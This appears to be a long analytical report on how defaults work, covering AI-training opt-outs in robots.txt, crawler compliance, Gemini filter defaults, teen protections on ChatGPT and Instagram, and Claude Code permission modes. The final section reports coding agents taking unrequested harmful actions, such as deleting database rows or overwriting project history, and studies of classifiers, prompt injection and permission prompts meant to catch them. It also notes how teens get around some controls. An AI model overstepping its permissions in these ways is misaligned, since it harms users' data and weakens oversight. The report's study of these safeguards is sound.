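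The timing is stronger evidence than the comparison between platforms. Lawenda looked up 25 Shoptet shops in Common Crawl's archive. For 23 of them, the refusal was missing from a copy made between 7 and 18 August 2026 and present in one made between 4 and 17 September. Twenty-three merchants are very unlikely to have added the same line independently within a few weeks, so Shoptet almost certainly added it for them in a single release. Lawenda also opened a trial shop in November and found the refusal already selected.

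This comes close to a natural experiment because the shops, their owners and the law stayed the same while the default changed. A full natural experiment would need counts of refusals on all Shoptet shops before the release, and on other Czech shops over the same weeks to detect any general rise. Lawenda crawled the whole list only once, in October, so the 25 archived shops show when the change happened but not how large it was.

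About 1% of Czech Shoptet shops carry a line permitting all uses, and nearly 39% carry no line at all. It would be surprising if so many merchants had found the setting and cleared it within two months when so few had chosen to permit training. Perhaps Shoptet did not apply the new default to every shop. If so, the 60% figure understates the share of merchants who keep the default when they get it.

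October was also very early to judge how long the default will last. Unlike employees in a savings plan, Shoptet merchants have little reason to revisit the choice, though some may if they come to think that refusing loses them customers. A second crawl in late 2027 would show how many had changed the setting.

### Whether something else explains the gap

Differences in customers' preferences seem unlikely to explain the table. IdoSell and Shoptet serve online shops, while Squarespace also attracts photographers, restaurants and people with portfolios. Merchants on IdoSell would have to want a refusal about 500 times as often as owners on Squarespace, but if anything, artists seem more likely than shopkeepers to object to AI training. At Shoptet, the refusals also appeared with the rollout, without any change of customers.

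National law is another possible cause. All five countries follow the same European directive, but their laws differ. Czech law requires an online refusal to be machine-readable, while Slovak law sets no particular form. Yet the two countries have similar patterns of refusal, and Shoptet serves both. Czech sites refuse more often than German ones by 3.24 percentage points, but the gap falls to 0.33 points once Lawenda accounts for each site's platform. Slovakia's gap with Germany falls from 2.36 points to 0.38. Platforms explain much less of Poland's gap with Germany, which falls only from 1.50 points to 1.24.

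Lawenda identified the platforms from robots.txt, the same file that carries the refusal. Shoptet and IdoSell shops were recognised by other parts of the file, such as the addresses of their shopping carts, so a shop without a refusal still counted towards its platform's total. However, a merchant who replaced the whole file was not counted, even if the purpose was to remove the refusal, so the 60% and 95% figures somewhat overstate how many merchants keep the default. Lawenda could recognise PixelX's customers only by the refusal itself, so there is no way to tell what share of them refuse.

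### Sites missing from the lists

The most serious weakness of these measurements is that site lists built from Common Crawl's records leave out many of the sites that refuse most clearly. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely appears in those records.

Lawenda measured this in Slovakia, whose domain registry publishes all 493,505 names ending in .sk. A random sample of 10,000 names contained 7,787 working sites.

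| Slovak sites | Common Crawl list | Random registry sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share that refuse | 2.94% | 4.30% |
| Refusals from platform defaults | 71% | 30% |
| Refusals from individual files | 22% | 47% |

The list missed about a third of Slovak refusals, and it missed some kinds more often than others. Shoptet's line refuses training without blocking CCBot, so Shoptet shops stay on the list. Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that use it were missing from the list.

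On the list, removing Shoptet's template would cut the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. In the registry sample, removing every platform default would cut it only from 4.30% to about 3.0%. Platform defaults therefore account for nearly a third of the country's refusals. The Czech figure of 78% probably has the same bias, but nobody can correct it the same way because the Czech registry does not publish its names.

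The missing sites also affect the comparison between defaults and options. Cloudflare's file appears on 0.6% of the working sites in the registry sample, but on only one of the 2,010 that were also on the list. The share of Cloudflare's customers who switch it on could therefore be several times the 2.1% maximum, though it is probably still far below Shoptet's 60%. Customers can also block AI crawlers in Cloudflare's network (Cloudflare, *Block AI Bots*). Lawenda points out that these blocks don't appear in the files, so some owners who seem to have kept the default may have refused this way.

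### Owners who refuse for themselves

Some groups of site owners often refuse AI training without a platform's help. In Lawenda's data, sites on a list of the world's most popular were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to refuse as other sites in the same country. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% refused. The rates were higher among news publishers. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news media, found that 38.1% of 504 publishers blocked GPTBot and 41.3% blocked CCBot, though about half blocked none of the 63 AI crawlers the survey tracked.

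Young software companies have the technical skill to block AI training crawlers but seldom do. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 companies backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator. Eighteen of them, or 3.2%, blocked a training crawler, and none of those blocks came from Cloudflare's ready-made file. Fifteen of the 18 files named the crawler they blocked, which looks more deliberate than a general rule, but Mehri and colleagues note that a template can also name a crawler. They run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

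Start-ups want people to find their websites, whereas publishers sell their text, so the low rate among start-ups may reflect what their owners want. This doesn't show that the owners of other small sites agree, since many probably know much less about crawlers.

A refusal can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. An owner who objects to training might therefore reasonably decide not to block crawlers, and a platform that refuses on the owner's behalf makes that decision for them.

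### How platforms design the setting

Shoptet tries to limit this drawback by letting merchants decide separately about search, AI answers and AI training. They can allow, disallow or leave unset each use of their pages. By default, Shoptet allows search, disallows training and leaves AI answers unset. Merchants who do nothing should therefore stay in search results. Maho, another shop platform, uses nearly the same default but explicitly allows AI answers, on the grounds that refusing them usually reduces a shop's traffic.

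Springnest's *Choosing how AI tools may use your content* describes a website builder that offers almost the same three choices but has the opposite default for training. All three boxes start ticked on both existing and new sites.

Squarespace site owners who want to refuse AI training have to find a setting and switch it on. Website Builder Expert's *Squarespace Users Stir Over AI Data Opt-Out Setting* reports that many owners had not known about the setting, and one called the arrangement "very shady". These complaints show that some owners were allowing training only because they had missed the setting. But they come from people who had just learned of it and disliked it, so most owners may feel differently.

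WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, could affect far more sites than any of these platforms. In *Reading Settings*, jeherve asks WordPress's developers to add an option for discouraging AI crawlers, a request that was still awaiting review in early 2026. Lawenda's results suggest that such an option would change a great many sites if it were on by default, but few if it were off.

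Cloudflare has used several designs at once. Its ready-made robots.txt is off until the site's owner turns it on. Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* shows that turning it on adds an "ai-train=no" line and rules closing the site to eight named AI crawlers. On the free plan, a site with no robots.txt of its own instead gets text that defines the Content Signals without choosing any of them, though a casual reader could easily mistake it for a refusal.

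Cloudflare's question to owners of new domains gives the clearest evidence of what an owner wants of all these designs, provided neither answer is preselected. Lawenda's data can't show how owners answered, because the blocking happens inside Cloudflare's network. If Cloudflare published the share who said yes, it would be the best available estimate of how many ordinary site owners object to AI crawlers when asked.

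In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would block training crawlers by default on new domains, but only on pages that display ads. They reasoned that an ad means the owner wants a person to see the page. Search crawlers would remain allowed. Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare also intended to move existing free customers to the new defaults if they had not changed their settings by that date.

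Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and Cloudflare said it would treat such crawlers according to the strictest rule that applied. Under this plan, a site that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot, so an owner who did nothing could have lost visitors from Google. On the day the defaults were due, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a control that lets a site refuse training but stay in search. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour such refusals and that Microsoft's support for them in robots.txt was still pending.

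Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that Cloudflare now also rewrites customers' robots.txt files on every plan to match the settings in their control panels, and that sites funded by ads disallow training by default. Later surveys of robots.txt may therefore find many more refusals. Unless researchers separate Cloudflare's defaults from its customers' decisions, they could mistake one company's new policy for a change of opinion across the web.

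### Whether crawlers obey

A site's refusal works only if crawlers obey it. In tests described in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), seven well-known training crawlers, including GPTBot, CCBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, respected robots.txt on the researchers' own websites. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. Of 23 third-party crawlers run by smaller operators, 20 never fetched the file.

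These tests are about two years old, and companies can change how their crawlers behave. A later study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. The study did not cover bots that hide their identity, so overall compliance could be lower.

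More recent figures come from TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for controlling bots. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* puts the share of AI bot requests that went against robots.txt at 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%. By the last quarter of that year, the share was 30%, according to Digiday. PPC Land reports that about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 had reached forbidden pages. That figure counts fetchers instead of requests, so it doesn't show that compliance improved.

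Little of this is evidence about training. A page fetcher opens a page because somebody has just asked a chatbot a question, and OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher for that reason. Anthropic says its fetcher obeys the file. TollBit counts every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, whether or not the operator has promised to obey robots.txt. Some of the rise during 2025 may have come from more people using chatbots to look things up.

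In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to trace how a page reaches a chatbot. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visiting crawler different details. For example, one crawler might read that a person came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months, they asked chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot gave a detail that only Google's crawler had seen, its information must have come through Google.

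Eighteen chatbots gave details that Seiden and colleagues could trace. Ten used material collected by a search engine's crawler, often one run by another company. Six used material fetched through requests that looked like they came from ordinary web browsers. An AI company's chatbot can therefore still get pages from a site whose owner has blocked that company's crawler by name.

Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and used robots.txt to disallow all crawlers on the other ten. One and two weeks later, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned details from both groups. This doesn't prove that any crawler broke the rules, because the chatbots or search engines could have stored the pages earlier. Duck.ai was the only chatbot that stopped using both groups of sites. The experiment tested live answers, not training, but in both cases a site's refusal can come after its pages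 have been copied. Shoptet's default arrived in August or September 2026, and AI companies may already have had copies of its shops' pages.

It is especially hard to check whether companies respect the refusals that Shoptet added. The owner of a site that blocks GPTBot can check the server logs to see whether it visited anyway. Shoptet's line allows crawlers to fetch the page and refuses only training, so the logs can't show whether a company ignored it. Content Signals make up 81% of the refusals on the Czech list, so for most of the sites that refuse training, only the AI companies know whether the refusal had any effect.

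## Records and tests of safety settings: content filters and teenage accounts

Defaults can protect people as well as allow companies to collect their data. Google publishes the default settings of Gemini's content filters, so anyone can compare old and new versions of the page to see how they have changed. Published defaults are less informative about teenagers' accounts, because the protections may not work. Outside groups have tested those protections by posing as teenagers.

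### How Gemini's filters came to start off

A business that builds an app on Gemini has had up to five thresholds to choose from for each category of harm.

| Threshold | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Block most | Anything with a low, medium or high rating |
| Block some | Anything with a medium or high rating |
| Block few | Only what has a high rating |
| Block none | Nothing, but the app still receives the ratings |
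| Off | Nothing, and the app receives no ratings |

In July 2024, Google's default was Block some for every category, which Google described as a baseline that would work for most uses. By November 2025, Google had made Block none the default for newer stable models in almost every category, while other models kept Block some. The current version of Google's *Safety settings* page lists Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

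Block none and Off let the same answers through, so the bigger change had already happened by November 2025. The later move to Off took the ratings away from app builders, who can use them to notice a series of worrying conversations. On Google's cloud service, Off is the default for recent models but Block none is not available to every customer, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Businesses without access to Block none therefore lose the ratings if they run Gemini without the filter.

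If an app's builder never set a threshold, the app uses the default of whichever model it runs on. Moving the app from an older model to a recent one can therefore turn the filter off without anyone deciding to. Google's cloud page makes this easy to miss. It lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but the instructions for a code example further down still label "Block some" as the default and suggest using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

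In 2024, Google told builders to adjust the safety settings only if their app consistently required it. It gives nearly the same advice now, although the filter's default has changed from on to off. Builders who treat a default as a recommendation, as some employees did with their retirement fund, would have kept the filter on in 2024 but would leave it off today.

The same threshold can also block different things on different Google services. The Gemini API blocks text based only on how likely it is to be harmful. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability rating than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. The cloud service's API uses both probability and severity by default. At the "Block some" threshold, it can therefore block text with a low probability rating but a high severity rating, which the Gemini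 API would allow.

Google's fixed protections still apply when the adjustable filters are off. Google says they cover severe harms and answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers. But the adjustable filters now include one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety filters, and it is also off by default.

### Whether an off filter means more harm

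Google explains the change by saying that the additional filters are off "due to the model's inherent safety" and that the model's default behaviour covers most uses. By this reasoning, a separate classifier to catch harmful answers is less necessary when the model has learned to decline harmful requests. That is plausible, but Google also warns on its cloud page that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. A filter would probably make the most difference for those requests.

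Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model gives 20 harmful answers in every 10,000 and its filter stops 15, so 5 reach users. A newer model gives 4, and with the filter off all 4 reach users. Google could truthfully say that users see fewer harmful answers than before. A critic could reply that the same filter would have stopped 3 of the 4. Only the critic's comparison, between the newer model with and without the filter, shows the effect of the default.

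To answer that question, researchers would send the same prompts to the same model, once with the filter off and once with it set to "Block some". The prompts would include both ordinary requests and deliberate attempts to get harmful answers. People who didn't know which setting had produced each answer would then judge the answers. Researchers would also have to count the harmless answers that the filter blocked, such as a scene for a crime writer or a reply to a nurse's question about overdoses, because avoiding those errors is a good reason to leave a filter off.

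Even that would measure only the filter's effect, not the default's effect across all apps. Changing Google's default would make little difference to users if most builders set their own thresholds or run their own moderation, but it could matter a great deal if most leave the setting alone. Google doesn't state on its pages about the filters how many builders change them, although it could presumably count the requests that arrive without a threshold.

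### Automatic protection on ChatGPT

OpenAI has moved towards stronger defaults for teenagers. When it launched parental controls in September 2025, its extra limits on graphic content, viral challenges, certain kinds of roleplay and extreme beauty ideals applied only to teenagers who had linked their account to a parent's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teenager had to send an invitation and the other had to accept it. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, pointed out that these protections worked only if parents knew about them, took the time to link accounts and got their teenager's permission.

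Each of these conditions can reduce the share of teenagers who have the protections. If half of parents knew about the controls, half of those sent an invitation and half of the invited teenagers accepted, only one teenager in eight would have the protections. The true shares could be different, and OpenAI does not say in either of its announcements about teenagers' accounts how many have been linked.

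ChatGPT for Teens made the content protections automatic. But if a teenager has no linked parent, nobody receives an alert when the teenager talks about suicide, and they have to set any quiet hours themselves.

The protective defaults for content also don't extend to data. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found that personalised ads and marketing measurement were on by default in the teenagers' accounts its testers created, although the testers saw no adverts on the free accounts they checked. The training switch is also on by default, as it is for adults.

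### What held up in the October 2026 tests

The institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. Most of the test accounts gave ages from 13 to 17 and kept the default settings. Many of the protections worked. ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of ChatGPT's crisis advice to be sound.

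It was less reliable at directing teenagers to sources of help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that responses to 201 of the 390 mental health prompts should include a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional.

| What ChatGPT's answer did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
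| Gave any of the resources the institute counted | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals, comes from the 74% figure. The answers that missed a referral may still have been useful, since nearly all answers told the teenager to talk to an adult. The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be due to chance. Hotline referrals fell by more, but the change varied widely by topic. The share of answers naming a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about drugs and alcohol.

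The new teen settings may not have caused these changes. OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that its tests cannot separate the effects of the settings from those of a model update. The test would have been cleaner if the institute had also sent the prompts to adult accounts in both periods, to see whether the answers to those accounts changed in the same way.

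OpenAI disputes the finding about referrals. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company says its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because the number of displays can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or when it offers help that nobody needs. For example, the institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the institute's experts thought none of them needed one. The useful figure would be the share of conversations needing a hotline in which ChatGPT gave one.

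### A default that looks like a lock

Parents can set Study Hours, during which a linked teenager's new chats start in Study mode. In that mode, ChatGPT is supposed to guide students through their homework instead of doing it for them. The setting works by putting "@study" at the start of each message. A teenager who deletes the prefix gets ordinary ChatGPT, which completed every assignment in the institute's tests.

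The institute calls Study Hours "a default, not a lock". OpenAI agrees, and told Fried that it had consulted education experts and teenagers and had deliberately left a way out. They disagree about whether a parent's choice should bind a teenager, which testing cannot settle. But parents need to know whether a setting is a default or a lock, because a parent who believes that Study Hours prevents ChatGPT from writing an essay may supervise homework less closely.

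A homework reminder was even weaker. With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed the reminder in 91% of 80 tests but completed the assignment in all of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. Quiet Hours is meant to be firmer because it locks teenagers out of the app, but testers could get around it by changing the device's time zone.

### The alerts that did not arrive

The most serious finding is that parents received no alerts when testers posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent and played four teenagers, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life and a 16-year-old who had been purging for a year. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures.

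OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's statement that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusions.

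OpenAI's explanation therefore probably accounts for only some of the missing alerts. The share depends on how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, which the institute doesn't report.

Four alerts arrived during the institute's longer tests, all on accounts where testers had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. But those accounts had presumably also been linked for much longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of history from that of time since linking. Testers could separate them by linking new accounts, waiting a day and starting the same conversations.

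OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. Until then, a parent who linked accounts out of worry about that evening had little way of knowing that alerts might not work yet. OpenAI announced eating disorder alerts on 18 August and launched them on 10 September.

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it reviews, according to ABC News. The funding gives no obvious reason to expect the tests to be biased in one direction. But the institute did not measure how often its testers agreed when scoring answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

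### Teenagers registered as adults

Automatic protection depends on OpenAI knowing who is a teenager. The institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle school homework and getting lifts from their parents. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but no account moved to the teen version.

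A seven-day test shows that a teenager can spend at least a week outside the teen version after stating their age. OpenAI says its age estimate can take up to two weeks, so a test this short can't establish that the system fails. OpenAI also says users get some added protection while they wait, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens.

Requiring several signals makes it less likely that an adult who mentions being 13 while joking, writing fiction or asking on behalf of a child will end up in the teen version. Faster placement would catch more teenagers but misplace more adults. Neither error rate can be estimated from the institute's tests, because it tested placement with only a few accounts, all of them imitating teenagers.

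### Instagram's longer record

Instagram has a longer record than any chatbot of using both optional tools and protective defaults for teenagers. In 2021, its owner Meta introduced Take a Break, an optional reminder to stop scrolling. Internal documents from a 2026 trial showed take-up of 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, according to eNCA (2026).

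The figure Meta gave the public sounded very different. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* reports that a company blog post said more than 90% of users who turned the feature on kept it on. Both figures can be correct, because the 90% leaves out everyone who never turned it on. A company could mislead people in the same way, by accident or on purpose, about any opt-in safety feature.

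In September 2024, Meta began placing teenagers in Teen Accounts automatically. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, lists the main defaults in its 2025 report *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. Accounts are private, messages and sensitive content have the strictest settings, teenagers get a notification to leave the app after 60 minutes in a day, and notifications are silent from 10 pm to 7 am. According to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, acknowledged in court that the low use of the Take a Break feature was disappointing. He said use had since improved a great deal and pointed to the time limits that are now on by default.

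Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* says that 97% of American teenagers aged 13 to 15 have stayed in the restrictions. Subtracting 1.8% from 97% would not measure a default effect, because the figures cover different features and teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, which makes the restrictions closer to a lock than a default. The 97% therefore doesn't show that teenagers like the settings or that their parents considered them. Some parents may have refused a request, others may never have received one, and some teenagers may not have thought it worth asking.

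Figures for sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds would be more informative, because teenagers of that age can change many of the settings themselves unless a parent has turned on supervision. Meta's page gives no figure for this age group or for how many parents use supervision. In court, Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teenage accounts with parental controls on.

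### Forty-seven safety tools

A safety setting that stays on helps only if it works. For the Fairplay report, Arturo Béjar, a former senior Meta engineer, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the 53 items on Meta's public list of Instagram safety tools. They created teenagers' accounts with every default in place and tested them right after sign-up and again two weeks later. They used other test accounts to pose as parents and as strangers trying to contact teenagers.

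Researchers rated 8 of 47 safety tools as working as advertised and 9 as helpful but limited. The remaining 30, or 64%, were ineffective or no longer available. *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working* (Alter, 2025) reports that adults could still message teenagers who did not follow them, and that Instagram still recommended sexual, violent and self-harm content to teenage accounts. Meta disputed the findings.

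The 64% is a share of tools, not of the harm that gets through. The tools come from Meta's list of announcements, which includes discontinued features such as the original Take a Break, and the percentage gives a minor tool the same weight as the controls on who can message a child. Fairplay also campaigns for stricter laws on social media. The failures of individual tools are stronger evidence than the total, especially because the sensitive content and messaging controls are among the defaults that Meta presents as the core of Teen Accounts.

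Alter describes a separate survey by advocacy groups in which nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had seen unsafe content and received unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months. Meta called the report "deeply subjective" and said teenagers in Teen Accounts were seeing less sensitive content and getting less unwanted contact. Exposure could have fallen and still be common, so researchers would need comparable figures from before September 2024 to know whether the defaults reduced it.

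A protective default has to reach the right people, stay on and work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company correctly places 80 of every 100 teenagers in protected accounts, 97% of those stay, and the protections block 70% of the harmful material they target. If all the teenagers would otherwise see similar amounts, the default prevents about 54% of their exposure. Persuading the last 3% to stay would add less than 2 percentage points, while placing every teenager correctly would add about 14 and blocking all the targeted material would add about 23. The default would prevent less than 54% if the teenagers who give a false age are also the ones most likely to look for harmful material.

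## Usage data from coding agents: permission prompts and automatic approval

Permission prompts are a protective default that interrupts users. A programmer using Claude Code in Manual mode has to approve most commands before the agent can run them, whereas a teenager may never notice a content filter. These interruptions give programmers a reason to switch away from the default even if no company encourages them to, and Anthropic has published figures on how many do.

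### What an agent can do without asking

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The program around the model checks the action against the session's permission mode and any rules the user has saved, then runs it, blocks it or shows a prompt. The result goes back to the model, which proposes its next action. One session can include hundreds of these steps, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

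Claude Code has six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Reads and edits files, and runs common file commands |
| Plan | Explores the project, but edits nothing until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Almost everything, unless the classifier blocks it |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
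| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no classifier |

Anthropic recommends the last mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, where a mistake can't reach anything valuable.

### How many users left Manual mode

Manual mode was Claude Code's default until August 2026. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Auto mode did not exist yet, so no classifier was reviewing actions for the user.

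In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, but adds that some users may have been adjusting the product to suit them as they got to know it. A third possibility is that people who reach 750 sessions were more relaxed about automatic approval from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to tell these explanations apart.

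Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but interruptions are not usually safety checks, since users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), or because it was slow or doing too much (17%).

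Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had permanently loosened the default by writing a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing programs that can themselves run almost any code. It's unclear whether these percentages are of all command-line users or only those who had written a rule. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection.

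OpenAI saw the same behaviour with its agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write overly permissive rules. They found such rules among a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI, who presumably know more about the risks than most people. Manual approval is therefore a slippery default, meaning one that people readily leave, but users left it largely because approving actions got in the way of their work.

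### Anthropic changes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it available to everyone in July. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. By late November, recent versions of Claude Code also started interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, including those for large companies.

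If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic's case for the change begins with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without thinking. The rate doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99.1% of the requests it received from Codex, though the two products require approval for different actions, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

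Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That doesn't show much about safety either, because many of these rejections are probably requests for a better plan. The button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", and the user can then say what to change.

### One dangerous command among the safe ones

To test whether people read permission prompts, researchers need to know which requests people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

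| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts might therefore help less than Anthropic's account of fatigue suggests.

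Anthropic designed and paid for this study, and the company wanted to change the default. The testers also had little reason to be careful, since they were working in a test environment, knew they were being evaluated, and could reasonably assume that no command would do real damage. Programmers would probably be more careful with their own code, so they would likely catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But to match the classifier, they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

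The classifier's 89% may also overstate its performance, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that even a perfect model can't settle some of these cases, because the user never wrote down the information needed to decide.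 A permission prompt at least gives the user a chance to supply that information.

Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than any protection from auto mode.

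### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other main comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data for training and analysis. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, along with how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions.

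These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often each mode leads to harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 20 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 317 manual sessions and 833 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. Auto sessions might be flagged more often because they run longer, or because a blocked command looks alarming even though it did no damage.

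Auto mode was still optional, so users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had told them that auto mode did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Programmers with access to live databases, whose agents can do the most damage, may therefore have stayed in Manual mode.

The gradual change of default allows a better comparison. From 14 August, auto mode was the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans but still optional for Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic could compare how the rate of serious harm changed in the two groups, counting every session in either mode. This would largely avoid the bias that arises when cautious and less cautious users choose different modes.

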